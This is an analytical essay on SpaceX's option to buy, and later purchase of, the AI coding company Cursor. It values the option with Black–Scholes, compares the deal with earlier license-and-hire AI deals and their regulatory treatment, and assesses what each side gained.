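Black and Scholes derived their formula by showing that a trader can copy an option's payoff. The trader holds some of the underlying asset, borrows money and adjusts the mix as the price moves. If the option costs more than the copy, traders can profit by selling the option, which pushes its price down. Nobody could do this with Cursor, because its shares did not trade. The 62% figure is useful for comparing the deal's terms with other assets, but no such trading pushed the $10 billion premium toward a fair value.

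The lack of a market also makes S a guess. The $50 billion came from a funding round that never closed, in which investors would have bought a small stake. SpaceX was considering buying the whole company, including its data and engineers, and could combine it with Colossus. Granda suggested to Lazarus that keeping Cursor away from rivals was another motive. V could therefore have been well above $50 billion, even if that was the right price for outside investors.

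Black–Scholes also assumes that the option holder can't influence the asset's value, but SpaceX could, by supplying or withholding computing. Hypercall says the formula does not capture this feedback, in which more computing leads to better AI models and a more valuable company. The feedback made the option more valuable to SpaceX than the formula suggests.

Part of the $10 billion may also have paid for Cursor's work on Grok. If that work was worth $3 billion to SpaceX whether or not it bought the company, the choice itself cost $7 billion. Assuming Cursor was worth $50 billion and the option had eight months to run, the implied volatility then falls from 62% to 43%, about the same as Nvidia's. Any free computing would instead add to the $10 billion. If SpaceX gave Cursor $1 billion of it and got nothing in return, the choice cost $11 billion and the implied volatility rises to 68%.

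SpaceX's early exercise is harder to explain. In the standard model, the holder of a call option on an asset that pays no dividends should wait until the last day, since the asset's value may still change. If the option ran until the end of December and volatility was 62%, exercising in mid-June gave up about $5.7 billion of option value at V = 60. At V = 90 the loss was only about $1.4 billion, because SpaceX would almost certainly have bought anyway.

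SpaceX may have valued Cursor well above $60 billion, or the option may have been about to expire. Waiting also had drawbacks that the model leaves out, because rivals were improving their coding tools and Cursor's staff could leave. SpaceX may also have wanted to commit while its shares were expensive, although under the pricing formula the benefit depended on the share price in August.

### Published analyses of the option

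The fullest published analysis is Hypercall's, from the day after the announcement. Hypercall is building a market for options on private companies, and its post presents the deal as evidence of demand for them. It correctly gives the strike as $50 billion, following a former Jane Street employee who had made the point on X. But it says SpaceX pays the $10 billion "regardless of what happens next" and has already paid it.

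The error has little effect on the arithmetic. Hypercall subtracts the $10 billion from the purchase price, so the totals are the same as under the actual contract. Only the timing differs, since neither fee was due while SpaceX was deciding. Hypercall gets an implied volatility of 58%, lower than 62% mainly because its calculation includes interest at about 5%. Moving the premium to the end lowers Hypercall's figure to about 56%.

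Hypercall's higher estimate, 91%, is much less reliable because it adds about $5 billion for computing, assuming that Cursor could use a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. Cursor reportedly had tens of thousands of chips. At the rates in SpaceX's other contracts and the 2025 rental market, 20,000 to 50,000 GPUs would cost about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion for eight months, and Cursor may have paid some or all of that.

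Hypercall also offers a calculator that reduces the strike by 15%, to $42.5 billion, because Cursor's owners might not be able to sell their SpaceX shares quickly. This is a mistake, because SpaceX's existing shareholders give up the same part of the company even if a restriction on selling makes the shares worth less to Cursor's owners. Their cost falls only if the shares are overpriced. In that case the discount should apply to the full $60 billion in shares but not to the cash fee, so the threshold at q = 0.85 is $41 billion.

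The same post compares the model's 43% chance of a purchase with the 78% on Manifold, a prediction site. Hypercall attributes the gap partly to strategic value, arguing that SpaceX might buy Cursor even if it was worth only $45 billion. But V should already include any strategic value to SpaceX. Black–Scholes also calculates the 43% as if the asset's value grew on average only at the interest rate, so it isn't a forecast. Manifold's users were right about the outcome, though a single deal can't show that 78% was the right probability.

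PitchBook made the correct comparison without using an option formula. It wrote that by walking away SpaceX would avoid "paying $50 billion" for technology that had not helped it, and $50 billion is the additional cost of buying ($60 billion less the $10 billion payment). PitchBook expected SpaceX to require a coding model that rivaled the best, which was a harder test than whether buying was worth another $50 billion. A decent model, together with Cursor's customers and data, could have been worth more than that to SpaceX. By June, Granda was telling Lazarus that the purchase was an easy decision "almost regardless" of whether Composer became a serious competitor.

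All of these calculations assume that SpaceX had not already decided whether to buy. On 19 May, more than three weeks before the listing, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX expected to go ahead with the purchase. The more certain SpaceX was from the start that it would buy, the more the arrangement resembled a purchase with a delayed signing. With the same eight months and 62% volatility, being free to walk away rather than bound to buy was worth only about $2 billion to SpaceX if it valued Cursor at $90 billion in April, and $10 billion if it valued Cursor at $50 billion.

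## Earlier AI deals that licensed technology and hired staff

In the two years before SpaceX bought Cursor, several large technology companies licensed an AI startup's technology and hired its leaders instead of buying the company. This gave them much of what they wanted, and the startup carried on with its remaining staff. Lawyers and journalists call these deals "acquihires" or "reverse acquihires". SpaceX had already hired two of Cursor's leaders in March 2026, and could have tried to license its technology and hire more of its staff.

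### How a license-and-hire deal works

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) gives an unusually full account of how such a deal fits together:

1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost the whole team accepted, including two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
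2. Microsoft paid for a nonexclusive license to Inflection's technology as it stood on the date of the agreement. Inflection could go on using the technology and license it to others.
3. Microsoft made a separate payment for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claim over the hiring.
4. Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
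5. For a transition period, some of the engineers who had moved to Microsoft gave Inflection technical support.

The waiver helps explain why a buyer pays at all. Engineers can usually change jobs freely, but founders who take nearly a whole company to a competitor risk being sued by the investors they leave behind. Paying for a license gives those investors some money and a reason not to sue.

The money normally goes to the startup, which then passes most of it to shareholders. Suppose a startup receives a $1 billion license fee and distributes all of it. An investor with 20% of the shares gets $200 million and still owns 20% of the startup. In an ordinary purchase, the investor would give up the shares for the money. But the shares the investor keeps may not be worth much once the founders and best engineers have left.

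The structure also lets the larger company leave behind what it doesn't want. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it had already built Copilot. This is a plausible reason, unrelated to regulators, to avoid a full purchase. Another advantage is that companies generally do not report these deals to the US antitrust agencies beforehand, as they would a large merger.

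### Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024

Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, according to MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds*. The CMA removed the sums from its published decision, so the figure comes from press reports. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and shifted its focus from Pi to selling AI models to businesses. By August 2024 it was preparing to limit how much people could use Pi.

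In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, along with other founders and many of the staff. Adept was building AI agents that operate ordinary office software. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million to license Adept's technology, less than the roughly $414 million Adept had raised from investors. Adept stopped developing its own general-purpose models, which would have required much more money, and continued as a small company working on agents.

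Google's deal with Character.AI that August was much larger, at a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google to start the company, and they returned with about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. The deal bought out Character.AI's investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. The company kept its app and millions of users, but moved away from training its own large models and relied more on other developers' models.

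All three startups had been trying to fund their own large models, which was becoming extremely expensive. Cursor faced a similar cost in April 2026, but it had annualized revenue of at least $2 billion and investors ready to put in another $2 billion, so it had much less reason to accept a deal that would take away its leaders.

### Meta and Scale AI

When Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the founder and chief executive of Scale AI, in June 2025, it also bought shares in the company. Scale supplies labeled data, which consists of examples that people have marked or written for a model to learn from. Wang went to Meta to work on "superintelligence" and took a small group of colleagues with him, according to Fortune (2025).

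Meta invested $14.35 billion in Scale, according to Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). Other accounts rounded this to $14.3 billion or about $15 billion, and Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort* gives $14.8 billion. In return, Meta received a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Dividing $14.35 billion by 0.49 values the whole company at about $29.3 billion, which matches the announced "over $29 billion".

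Scale distributed the proceeds of the investment to its shareholders and to employees with vested equity, whereas a startup usually keeps such money to spend. The recipients also kept their stakes. Wang stayed on Scale's board, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Droege, became interim chief executive.

Scale's business suffered quickly. It had labeled data for most of the leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. Although Meta had no votes, its ownership worried customers who competed with it, because Meta might learn what they were working on. Google and Microsoft began moving work elsewhere, according to Particle.news. In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, roughly 14% of its staff.

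A similar worry could arise for Cursor, whose users choose among models from companies that compete with SpaceX. When Scale's customers left, its remaining owners bore much of the loss, but once SpaceX owned all of Cursor, any such loss fell on SpaceX's shareholders, including Cursor's former owners.

### Google and Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, was the startup most like Cursor. It sold an AI code editor based on Visual Studio Code and depended on models from companies that also wanted to sell coding tools. But it was much smaller, with annualized revenue of about $82 million in July 2025, when Cursor's had already passed $500 million.

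OpenAI agreed in early May 2025 to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. The same day, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, posted on X that a big announcement was coming the next day, but none came.

While the purchase was pending, Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic gave it only a few days' notice in June, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find capacity through other suppliers or ask users to bring their own Claude accounts. That experience shows why Cursor would want its merger agreement with SpaceX to protect it if a model supplier cut it off over the deal.

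OpenAI's talks to buy Windsurf ended in July without a sale, partly because of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The contract would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, even though Microsoft sold a competing tool, GitHub Copilot.

On 11 July Google hired Mohan, his cofounder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff for its AI division, DeepMind. Google also got a nonexclusive license to some of Windsurf's technology but took no stake or control, according to Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*. About 40 of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees moved, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*.

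The $2.4 billion was widely described as a license fee. Walker (2025), in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, wrote that Windsurf would pay the fee to shareholders as a dividend. But the total also included pay for the people Google hired, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*. Later press reports said the money was split about evenly between shareholders and those employees. If so, about $1.2 billion went to shareholders, mainly investors, and a similar amount to some 40 employees. The employees' share averages about $30 million each, although the two founders reportedly got a large part of that share.

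Most employees had no such offer, and a dividend may pay them nothing even if they hold stock options. Suppose a startup pays a dividend of $12 a share. An employee with options to buy 10,000 shares at $2 owns no shares yet, so receives nothing unless the company makes a special adjustment. If a buyer instead acquired the whole company at $12 a share, the same options would be worth $100,000, or would become options on the buyer's stock. Cursor's employees were treated in the second way.

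Windsurf's remaining staff heard about the Google deal on a Friday. Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive and later described a bleak company meeting where a few people cried. That evening he began talking to Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. They signed a deal the following Monday, 14 July.

Cognition bought Windsurf itself, including the editor, the brand, the customers and the staff Google had not hired. By then the company was worth much less than the $3 billion OpenAI had offered. Cognition gave every employee a financial share in the deal, removed the minimum period they had to work before earning any stock, and sped up vesting for work they had already done. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was no longer the buyer.

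About three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of the people it had taken on and offered the other 200 or so a buyout worth nine months' salary. It told those who stayed to expect to work more than 80 hours a week. The employees still did much better financially than they would have with Google's deal alone.

OpenAI never obtained a binding right to buy at a fixed price, as SpaceX later did from Cursor. Depending on its terms, such a right might have kept Google from licensing the technology, but it could not have stopped Mohan and Chen from resigning. SpaceX dealt with the risk of resignations separately, through revest agreements with some of Cursor's key people.

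### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia's deal with Groq on 24 December 2025 was the largest of the license-and-hire deals. Groq designs chips for inference (running trained AI models), which compete with Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia got a nonexclusive license and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Groq said it would remain an independent company and its cloud service would continue without interruption.

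About 90% of the staff were expected to move to Nvidia, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. Google had taken about one in six of Windsurf's employees. Groq's employees also had much better terms:

- Those who moved got cash for the shares they had already earned, and Nvidia stock that vests over time in place of the rest.
- About 50 of them got their whole stock package early and in cash.
- Those who stayed also got cash for their earned shares, along with a stake in the continuing company.
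- People with less than a year at Groq did not have to wait for their first anniversary to earn any stock.

The public criticism of the Windsurf deal may have influenced these terms, though neither company has said so.

Axios and others valued Nvidia's deal with Groq at about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's $6.9 billion valuation a few months earlier. Nvidia's annual report gives a total of $17 billion, with $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4.0 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The $3 billion difference may be Nvidia stock that employees still had to earn, which accounting rules generally treat as pay for future work rather than part of the price.

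In the same accounts, Nvidia attributed $2.5 billion of the $17 billion to Groq's developed technology and $14.4 billion, about 85%, to goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that exceeds the value of the separate assets a buyer can identify, and it includes the value of having a trained team. Under US accounting rules, a company records new goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia treated the deal as an acquisition in its accounts. "License" is therefore a poor description of what most of the money bought. The accounting does not settle whether Nvidia should have reported a merger, because antitrust law uses different tests.

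Groq survived and raised $650 million in June 2026 under a new chief executive, Adam Winter, and many of the investors had received payouts from Nvidia's money in December, according to The Next Web's *Groq’s $650M raise*. Groq did not disclose its new valuation. The investors evidently thought the remaining company had some future, though they were reinvesting only a small part of a very large gain.

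Nvidia had made a smaller deal of the same kind in September 2025, when it spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica and hire its chief executive. Enfabrica makes equipment for connecting AI chips. In January 2026, Google DeepMind licensed technology from Hume AI, whose voice software responds to a speaker's emotions, and hired its chief executive, Alan Cowen, along with about seven engineers.

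### How regulators treated these deals

#### United States

The size threshold for reporting an acquisition under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act was $133.9 million in 2026, far below the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq. But the act covers purchases of voting shares and assets, and the license-and-hire deals consisted of other transactions. Lawyers generally don't count a nonexclusive license as an asset purchase, because the startup remains free to use its technology, and they usually don't count hiring employees as one either. The shares Meta bought carried no voting rights.

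The agencies can still investigate an unreported deal and ask a court to undo it, as Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member Mark Meador pointed out in Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). But if employees have moved and the startup has distributed the money by then, a court would have trouble restoring the old company.

An anti-avoidance rule also requires regulators to ignore any device companies use to avoid the filing requirement and to look at the substance of the transaction. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cited this rule in a March letter to Nvidia, arguing that the company had acquired Groq in all but name. Other companies could still license Groq's technology, but a license was worth less to them once the engineers who would improve the technology worked for Nvidia.

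That argument is strong for Groq, where most of the staff left together, but weaker for Windsurf, because another company bought the product three days later and kept selling it. Nvidia defended the Groq deal by saying that the American system had worked as intended to reward entrepreneurs and benefit consumers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, notes that this defends the result but doesn't address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review. Stanciuc also expects a case to be difficult, because merger cases usually depend on whether control of a company has changed hands.

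The agencies became more critical during 2026. In January, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the commission was beginning to examine whether acquihires were attempts to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In March, a senior FTC official argued that these deals are clearly acquisitions of assets, according to Koenig's *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'* (2026). If a court agreed, companies would have to report most large deals of this type in advance. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called such deals a "red flag", according to the law firm Torys (2026).

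Ferguson told MLex (2026) that by June the FTC was finding more of the deals before they closed, but was still studying whether its existing powers were enough. So the commission was not sure that the theory its staff had put forward in March would work.

The most important test is the Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia and Groq, which began shortly after the December announcement and became public in September 2026. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek a fine, but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). A fine for failing to file would probably do little to discourage other companies, because the maximum is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million a year, which is roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

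US agencies also reportedly asked questions about the three deals of 2024, but brought no case over any of them.

#### United Kingdom

The CMA took the broadest view of what counts as a merger. It decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was one, although Inflection still existed and kept its own shareholders. The UK test is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and part of a business's activities can count as an enterprise. The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so the team that develops it is the core of the business. Hiring such a team could be enough by itself to count as a merger. Microsoft also had the license, which let the team continue its earlier plans.

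The deal also had to be large enough in the UK market. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK chatbot visits, with Inflection adding between 0 and 5 percentage points.

The CMA claimed the power to review the deal, then cleared it almost six months after Microsoft announced the hiring, because Pi had few users, had struggled to attract more, and had features that competitors could easily copy. The CMA's reasoning remains a warning to companies planning similar deals that it could review them too. Because it cleared this one, it did not have to answer the harder question of how it would reverse such a deal.

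#### European Union

The European Commission also thought that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection's position in the market, but it could not review the deal because Inflection's sales were below the EU's merger thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

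Germany's competition authority reached a similar position that November. It considered the Inflection deal a merger under German law, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to review it.

The court's ruling still lets a member state that has its own power to call in small mergers refer one to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. How Europe treats a license-and-hire deal therefore depends less on whether it counts as a merger than on how much business the startup does there and which countries have call-in powers.

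### An option to buy a drug company

SpaceX's right to buy Cursor more closely resembles a deal in the drug industry. In January 2019 the drugmaker Alexion bought a minority stake in Caelum Biosciences, which was developing an antibody for a rare disease called AL amyloidosis. Alexion also got an exclusive option to buy the rest of Caelum on terms the two companies had already agreed. It committed up to $60 million to buy the stake and help pay for the drug's development.

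Alexion was originally going to decide whether to use the option after seeing data from a Phase 2 trial, a mid-sized study that tests whether a drug seems to work. The companies later moved the decision until after Phase 3, the large trials that regulators usually require for approval. This kind of option suits drug development because each trial produces a lot of information at a fairly predictable time. The buyer can wait for that information before paying for the whole company, while the startup gets money to run the trial.

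AstraZeneca bought Alexion in 2021 and exercised the option that autumn, although it had the right to wait for the Phase 3 results. It paid about $150 million up front and promised up to $350 million more if the drug met regulatory and sales targets. In July 2025 AstraZeneca announced that the drug had missed the main goal of its Phase 3 trials.

SpaceX also supplied something the startup needed to develop its product and had a price fixed in advance. But it disclosed no technical trigger, such as a finished model or a certain test score. Alexion paid at the start and could lose that money if it never bought Caelum, whereas SpaceX would owe its fees only at the end. A large part of Alexion's price also depended on the drug's later success, while SpaceX's price was the same however well Cursor's next model performed.

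### How SpaceX–Cursor compares

The table compares the arrangements after they took effect. "No filing known" means that neither company is publicly known to have reported the deal for merger review.

| Deal | Who owned the startup afterward | What was certain, and what was conditional | Who got the money | Did staff move together? | When merger review applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, 2024 | Its existing shareholders | License and hiring went ahead | Inflection, its investors and the people hired | Almost all | In the UK, after completion |
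| Amazon–Adept, 2024 | Its existing shareholders | License and hiring went ahead | Adept, its investors and the people hired | Many did | No filing known; US questions later |
| Google–Character.AI, 2024 | Its remaining shareholders | License and hiring went ahead | Investors and staff | About 30 of 130 | No filing known; US questions later |
| Meta–Scale AI, 2025 | Meta 49%, without votes; others 51% | Investment and hiring went ahead | Shareholders and staff with earned equity | A small group | No filing known |
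| Google–Windsurf, 2025 | Cognition, from three days later | License and hiring went ahead after OpenAI's purchase failed | Investors and about 40 hires; other staff through Cognition | About 40 of 250 | No filing known |
| Nvidia–Groq, 2025 | Its existing shareholders | $13.0 billion at closing, $4.0 billion within a year | Shareholders and staff | About 90% | US investigation after the deal |
| Alexion–Caelum, 2019–2021 | Alexion, after it exercised the option | Stake certain; full purchase optional | Caelum first, then its other shareholders | Yes, with the company | At the purchase, if large enough |
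| SpaceX–Cursor, 2026 | SpaceX | Right to buy certain; either the purchase or, if SpaceX ended the option, $10 billion | Shareholders and holders of employee awards, in SpaceX stock | Yes, with the company | Before closing |

The SpaceX–Cursor deal ended as an ordinary purchase of a whole company, so it belongs only loosely with the license-and-hire deals. SpaceX got the product, customers and contracts as well as the technology and people. Cursor's old investors were not left with a smaller company, and no employees were left needing a second buyer. The main regulatory complaint against the other deals also doesn't apply, because SpaceX could not close the purchase until the antitrust waiting period had ended.

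The arrangement more closely resembled the earlier deals during the eight weeks before SpaceX exercised the option, when the two companies shared technical work without having to report a merger. Even then, Cursor's leaders ran an independent company, and its investors had received nothing. If SpaceX had decided not to buy Cursor, it would have had to pay the company without getting the kind of team that Microsoft, Google and Nvidia had paid for.

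## What each side gained and gave up

Cursor had enough money but too few chips. At the end of its fiscal year it had $3.1 billion in assets, mostly cash, and about $550 million in liabilities, according to Garfinkle, and investors were ready to put in another $2 billion. The deal with SpaceX gave it computing capacity at once. It also protected Cursor's owners in case rivals overtook the company. Lazarus recalls that three months before the purchase, people in Silicon Valley already expected Cursor to fail because it seemed to be losing ground to Claude Code and Codex.

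### What Cursor gave up for its price

The $60 billion price was 20% above the valuation Cursor was negotiating in April. PitchBook reported a 100% premium because it compared the price with Cursor's November 2025 valuation. The 20% figure better measures what Cursor gained by choosing SpaceX, since investors were already close to investing at the April valuation.

The funding round would have given investors about 4% of the company ($2 billion out of $50 billion) and left the existing owners in control. They could have sold later, to anyone, at whatever price Cursor had reached. By granting the option, they gave up that chance and any value above $60 billion. In return, Cursor could drop the round fairly safely, because it would get $10 billion if SpaceX didn't buy it, five times what the round would have raised.

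The rival bids Cursor gave up are hard to value. Microsoft had looked at Cursor and decided not to bid, and Cursor had turned down OpenAI twice. Google was another possible buyer. It had spent $2.4 billion on Windsurf's leaders and technology a year earlier, and its parent, Alphabet, already owned part of Cursor, according to Barchart's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor*. But there is no public evidence that anyone was preparing to offer more than $60 billion.

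### Founders, investors, employees and customers

Cursor co-founder Michael Truell became, on paper, one of the youngest billionaires in history at 25, but gave up the independence that Cursor's leaders had wanted to keep when OpenAI approached them. He told employees in June that the merger was "a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making", according to a Business Insider report recounted in *SpaceX Confirms It Is Buying AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). By December he was a senior vice president in the AI division of SpaceX, where Musk controls nearly all the votes. Another founder, Arvid Lunnemark, had left Cursor in October 2025.

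**Investors.** The gain depended mostly on when an investor had bought in:

| Valuation date | Cursor's valuation | $60 billion as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $400 million | 150 |
| January 2025 | $2.5 billion | 24 |
| June 2025 | $9.9 billion | 6 |
| November 2025 | $29.3 billion | 2 |

The earlier investors' actual returns were lower, because Cursor issued new shares in each later round. Still, even the investors in the last round doubled their money on paper in nine months. OpenAI's startup fund led the first round in 2023, so if it kept its stake, it made a very large profit from the sale of Cursor to an OpenAI competitor.

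The investors received SpaceX shares that they could not immediately sell, so their final return is not yet known. SpaceX closed at $137.92 on 30 November, about 5% above the estimated average price used for the purchase.

**Employees.** Most employees kept their stock awards in converted form, but the awards now depend mainly on rockets, Starlink and rented computing. They may one day depend on cars too, since SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its third-quarter report, mentions that the company has been evaluating a combination with Tesla. SpaceX was worth about $1.87 trillion at the end of November, so if Cursor doubled in value from $60 billion to $120 billion, SpaceX's shares would rise by only about 3%, whereas Cursor's own shares would have doubled. However, employees are much better protected if Cursor fails.

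SpaceX's accounts indicate roughly how much of the price depends on employees staying. Under US accounting rules, the purchase price was $42.5 billion, and another $23.4 billion was equity awards for employees' future service, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. The shares SpaceX issued at closing were worth about $53 billion that day, so roughly $10 billion of them apparently did not count toward the purchase price. The most likely explanation is the revest agreements, which made some of those shares conditional on employees staying.

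The two accounting figures add up to $65.9 billion, more than the advertised $60 billion. Part of the difference probably comes from valuing the shares on the closing date instead of over the seven days before it. SpaceX may also have granted new awards to retain employees.

Cursor's customers had no say in the sale. They gained from the models that Cursor trained with SpaceX's chips, but their editor now belonged to a company with its own models to promote.

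### How revenue growth changed the bargain

The price stayed at $60 billion while Cursor kept growing. At face value, the published figures put annualized revenue at $2 billion in April, $3 billion in May and $4 billion in June, so the price fell from 30 times revenue to 20 and then 15. But Barchart and IDC both put the June figure at about $2.6 billion, which would mean revenue had fallen since May.

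Cursor brought in $608 million between the closing on 14 August and 30 September. Ehsan and 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, both take this figure from SpaceX's results. Over 48 days, that is about $12.7 million a day, or $4.6 billion a year.

Suppose revenue grew at a steady rate from $2 billion in mid-February to $4.6 billion in early September. The table compares that path with the published figures:

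| Time | Published annualized revenue | Price as a multiple | Revenue with steady growth | Price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | $2 billion | 30 | $2.6 billion | 23 |
| Late May | $3 billion | 20 | $3.0 billion | 20 |
| Mid-June | $2.6 billion or $4 billion | 23 or 15 | $3.3 billion | 18 |
| Early September | $4.6 billion | 13 | $4.6 billion | 13 |

The $3 billion reported in May fits steady growth well. PitchBook's $2 billion was a February figure and already out of date in April, and the $2.6 billion that appeared in June was probably about two months old. Sacra's estimate of $4 billion in May is harder to explain, because it would mean that revenue grew by only about 15% over the next three and a half months, a very sudden slowdown. The figure may count the yearly value of signed contracts, some of which had not yet started. Steady growth is only an assumption, though,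 and actual growth was surely less smooth.

On this path, revenue doubled about every five and a half months, compared with every four months in the second half of 2025. Growth was still fast but slowing, which would normally lower the multiple a buyer would pay.

Cursor's owners probably lost out by fixing the price at $60 billion. The $50 billion valuation in April was about 19 times Cursor's estimated revenue at the time. At the same multiple, Cursor would have been worth $63 billion when SpaceX signed the merger agreement in June and $88 billion in early September, so most of the potential loss came after the signing. The $88 billion figure is probably too high, because the multiple would have fallen and some of the growth may have depended on SpaceX's chips. But $60 billion was only about 13 times September revenue, and it seems likely that an independent company growing this fast could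 have sold for more.

### What SpaceX gained and paid

SpaceX got a product that large companies already used. By June, 67% of the Fortune 500 were using Cursor's tools, which generated 150 million lines of code a day for business customers, according to Lazarus. Cursor's revenue from those customers tripled in the first quarter. Building a similar product around Grok would have taken SpaceX years and might have failed.

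SpaceX also got the developer data it had described in its prospectus and engineers who knew how to use it. Morningstar saw the purchase mainly as a quick way to bring in a team that could improve Grok's coding. The data is worth much less without people who can turn it into training tasks.

The option also helped SpaceX's pitch to investors before SpaceX had given up any shares for it. SpaceX included Cursor in its prospectus, although PitchBook had expected it to use the uncertain timing to leave Cursor out. Garfinkle thought the possible purchase clearly played a key role in how SpaceX described its place in AI. Nobody can say how much this added to the offering. A 1% higher share price would have brought SpaceX about $860 million more for the same number of shares, which is useful but small next to the $60 billion purchase price.

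Investors seemed to like the purchase at first. SpaceX's shares rose about 5% before the market opened on 16 June, to roughly $201, according to Barchart. This is weak evidence, since the stock had been trading for only two days and was moving sharply anyway. The stock had lost all the gain by August.

SpaceX had eight weeks to watch Cursor before committing itself. In that time, Cursor released Composer 2.5 and, on the steady-growth estimate, increased its revenue by about a quarter. SpaceX got both improvements at the price set in April.

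In return, SpaceX's shareholders accepted dilution of about 3% at the closing, with more to come as employees earn their awards. If SpaceX spreads the cost of the $23.4 billion in awards evenly over four years, a common vesting period, the non-cash expense would be nearly $5.9 billion a year, more than Cursor's annualized revenue in September.

SpaceX also took on the risk of combining the two businesses while it was still rebuilding the AI division that Cursor's engineers joined.

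### PitchBook's criticism

In its April note, PitchBook criticized SpaceX's valuation more than the price of Cursor, which it called "rich but not irrational" for a coding tool with real business customers. SpaceX was rumored to be seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, while PitchBook valued its rocket and satellite businesses at about $1.5 trillion. PitchBook called the rest "narrative premium" and saw xAI as its main source.

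One argument is that xAI still could not match the leading AI companies after absorbing huge sums, including $13 billion for chips and data centers in 2025 and a $17.5 billion debt repayment, and that it expected to lose money until at least 2029. If its own models were competitive, SpaceX would not need to pay outsiders at least $10 billion to train models on its machines. The Cursor deal therefore gave investors a new reason to believe in the AI division without showing that the division worked. PitchBook considered Cursor the clear winner.

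Much of this criticism is persuasive about xAI but less so about Cursor, because companies usually buy what they can't make well themselves. We can't tell from SpaceX's need for a coding product whether $60 billion was too much for one.

### The case for the price

Asplund argues that SpaceX can do in AI what it did with rockets, where it cut costs by making most of the parts itself. It would own everything from the chips to the model to the program that developers use. The argument has some merit, because Cursor had been paying competitors for models and lacked the chips to replace them. But the comparison is imperfect because many developers care a lot about which model writes their code, whereas satellite operators don't much care who made the rocket's engine.

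A better argument, in my view, would start from what SpaceX paid with.

Excluding Cursor, SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was about $56 billion at an annual rate. Cursor's was $4.6 billion, about 8% of that, and SpaceX bought the company with new shares and awards equal to about 3.5% of SpaceX. Cursor was therefore much cheaper than SpaceX per dollar of revenue. This comparison justifies the share exchange better than it justifies the $60 billion price, because SpaceX's shares may be overpriced, as Morningstar believes, and because it measures revenue rather than profit.

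### The results since the closing

SpaceX's third-quarter accounts are the first real test of what it gained. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue rose 161% from a year earlier to $14.6 billion and that the company made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first since listing. The AI segment brought in $7.56 billion, up from $2.56 billion in the second quarter.

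Cursor accounted for only about 12% of that jump. Its $608 million was about 8% of the segment's revenue. Renting out computers contributed far more. Anthropic's contract alone is worth $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, about half of the segment's revenue. Ehsan correctly points out that the segment's growth without acquisitions was lower than the headline 830%, but removing Cursor only lowers it to about 755%.

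These results weaken PitchBook's claim that the AI division had no clear way to earn back its costs. They are much weaker evidence against its doubts about the division's models, since most of the new money seems to come from renting chips to companies with better models. SpaceX also still invested $19.6 billion in the quarter, more than its revenue. Starlink and related services earned $2.37 billion of the $2.79 billion operating profit, while rockets and AI together earned only about $0.4 billion.

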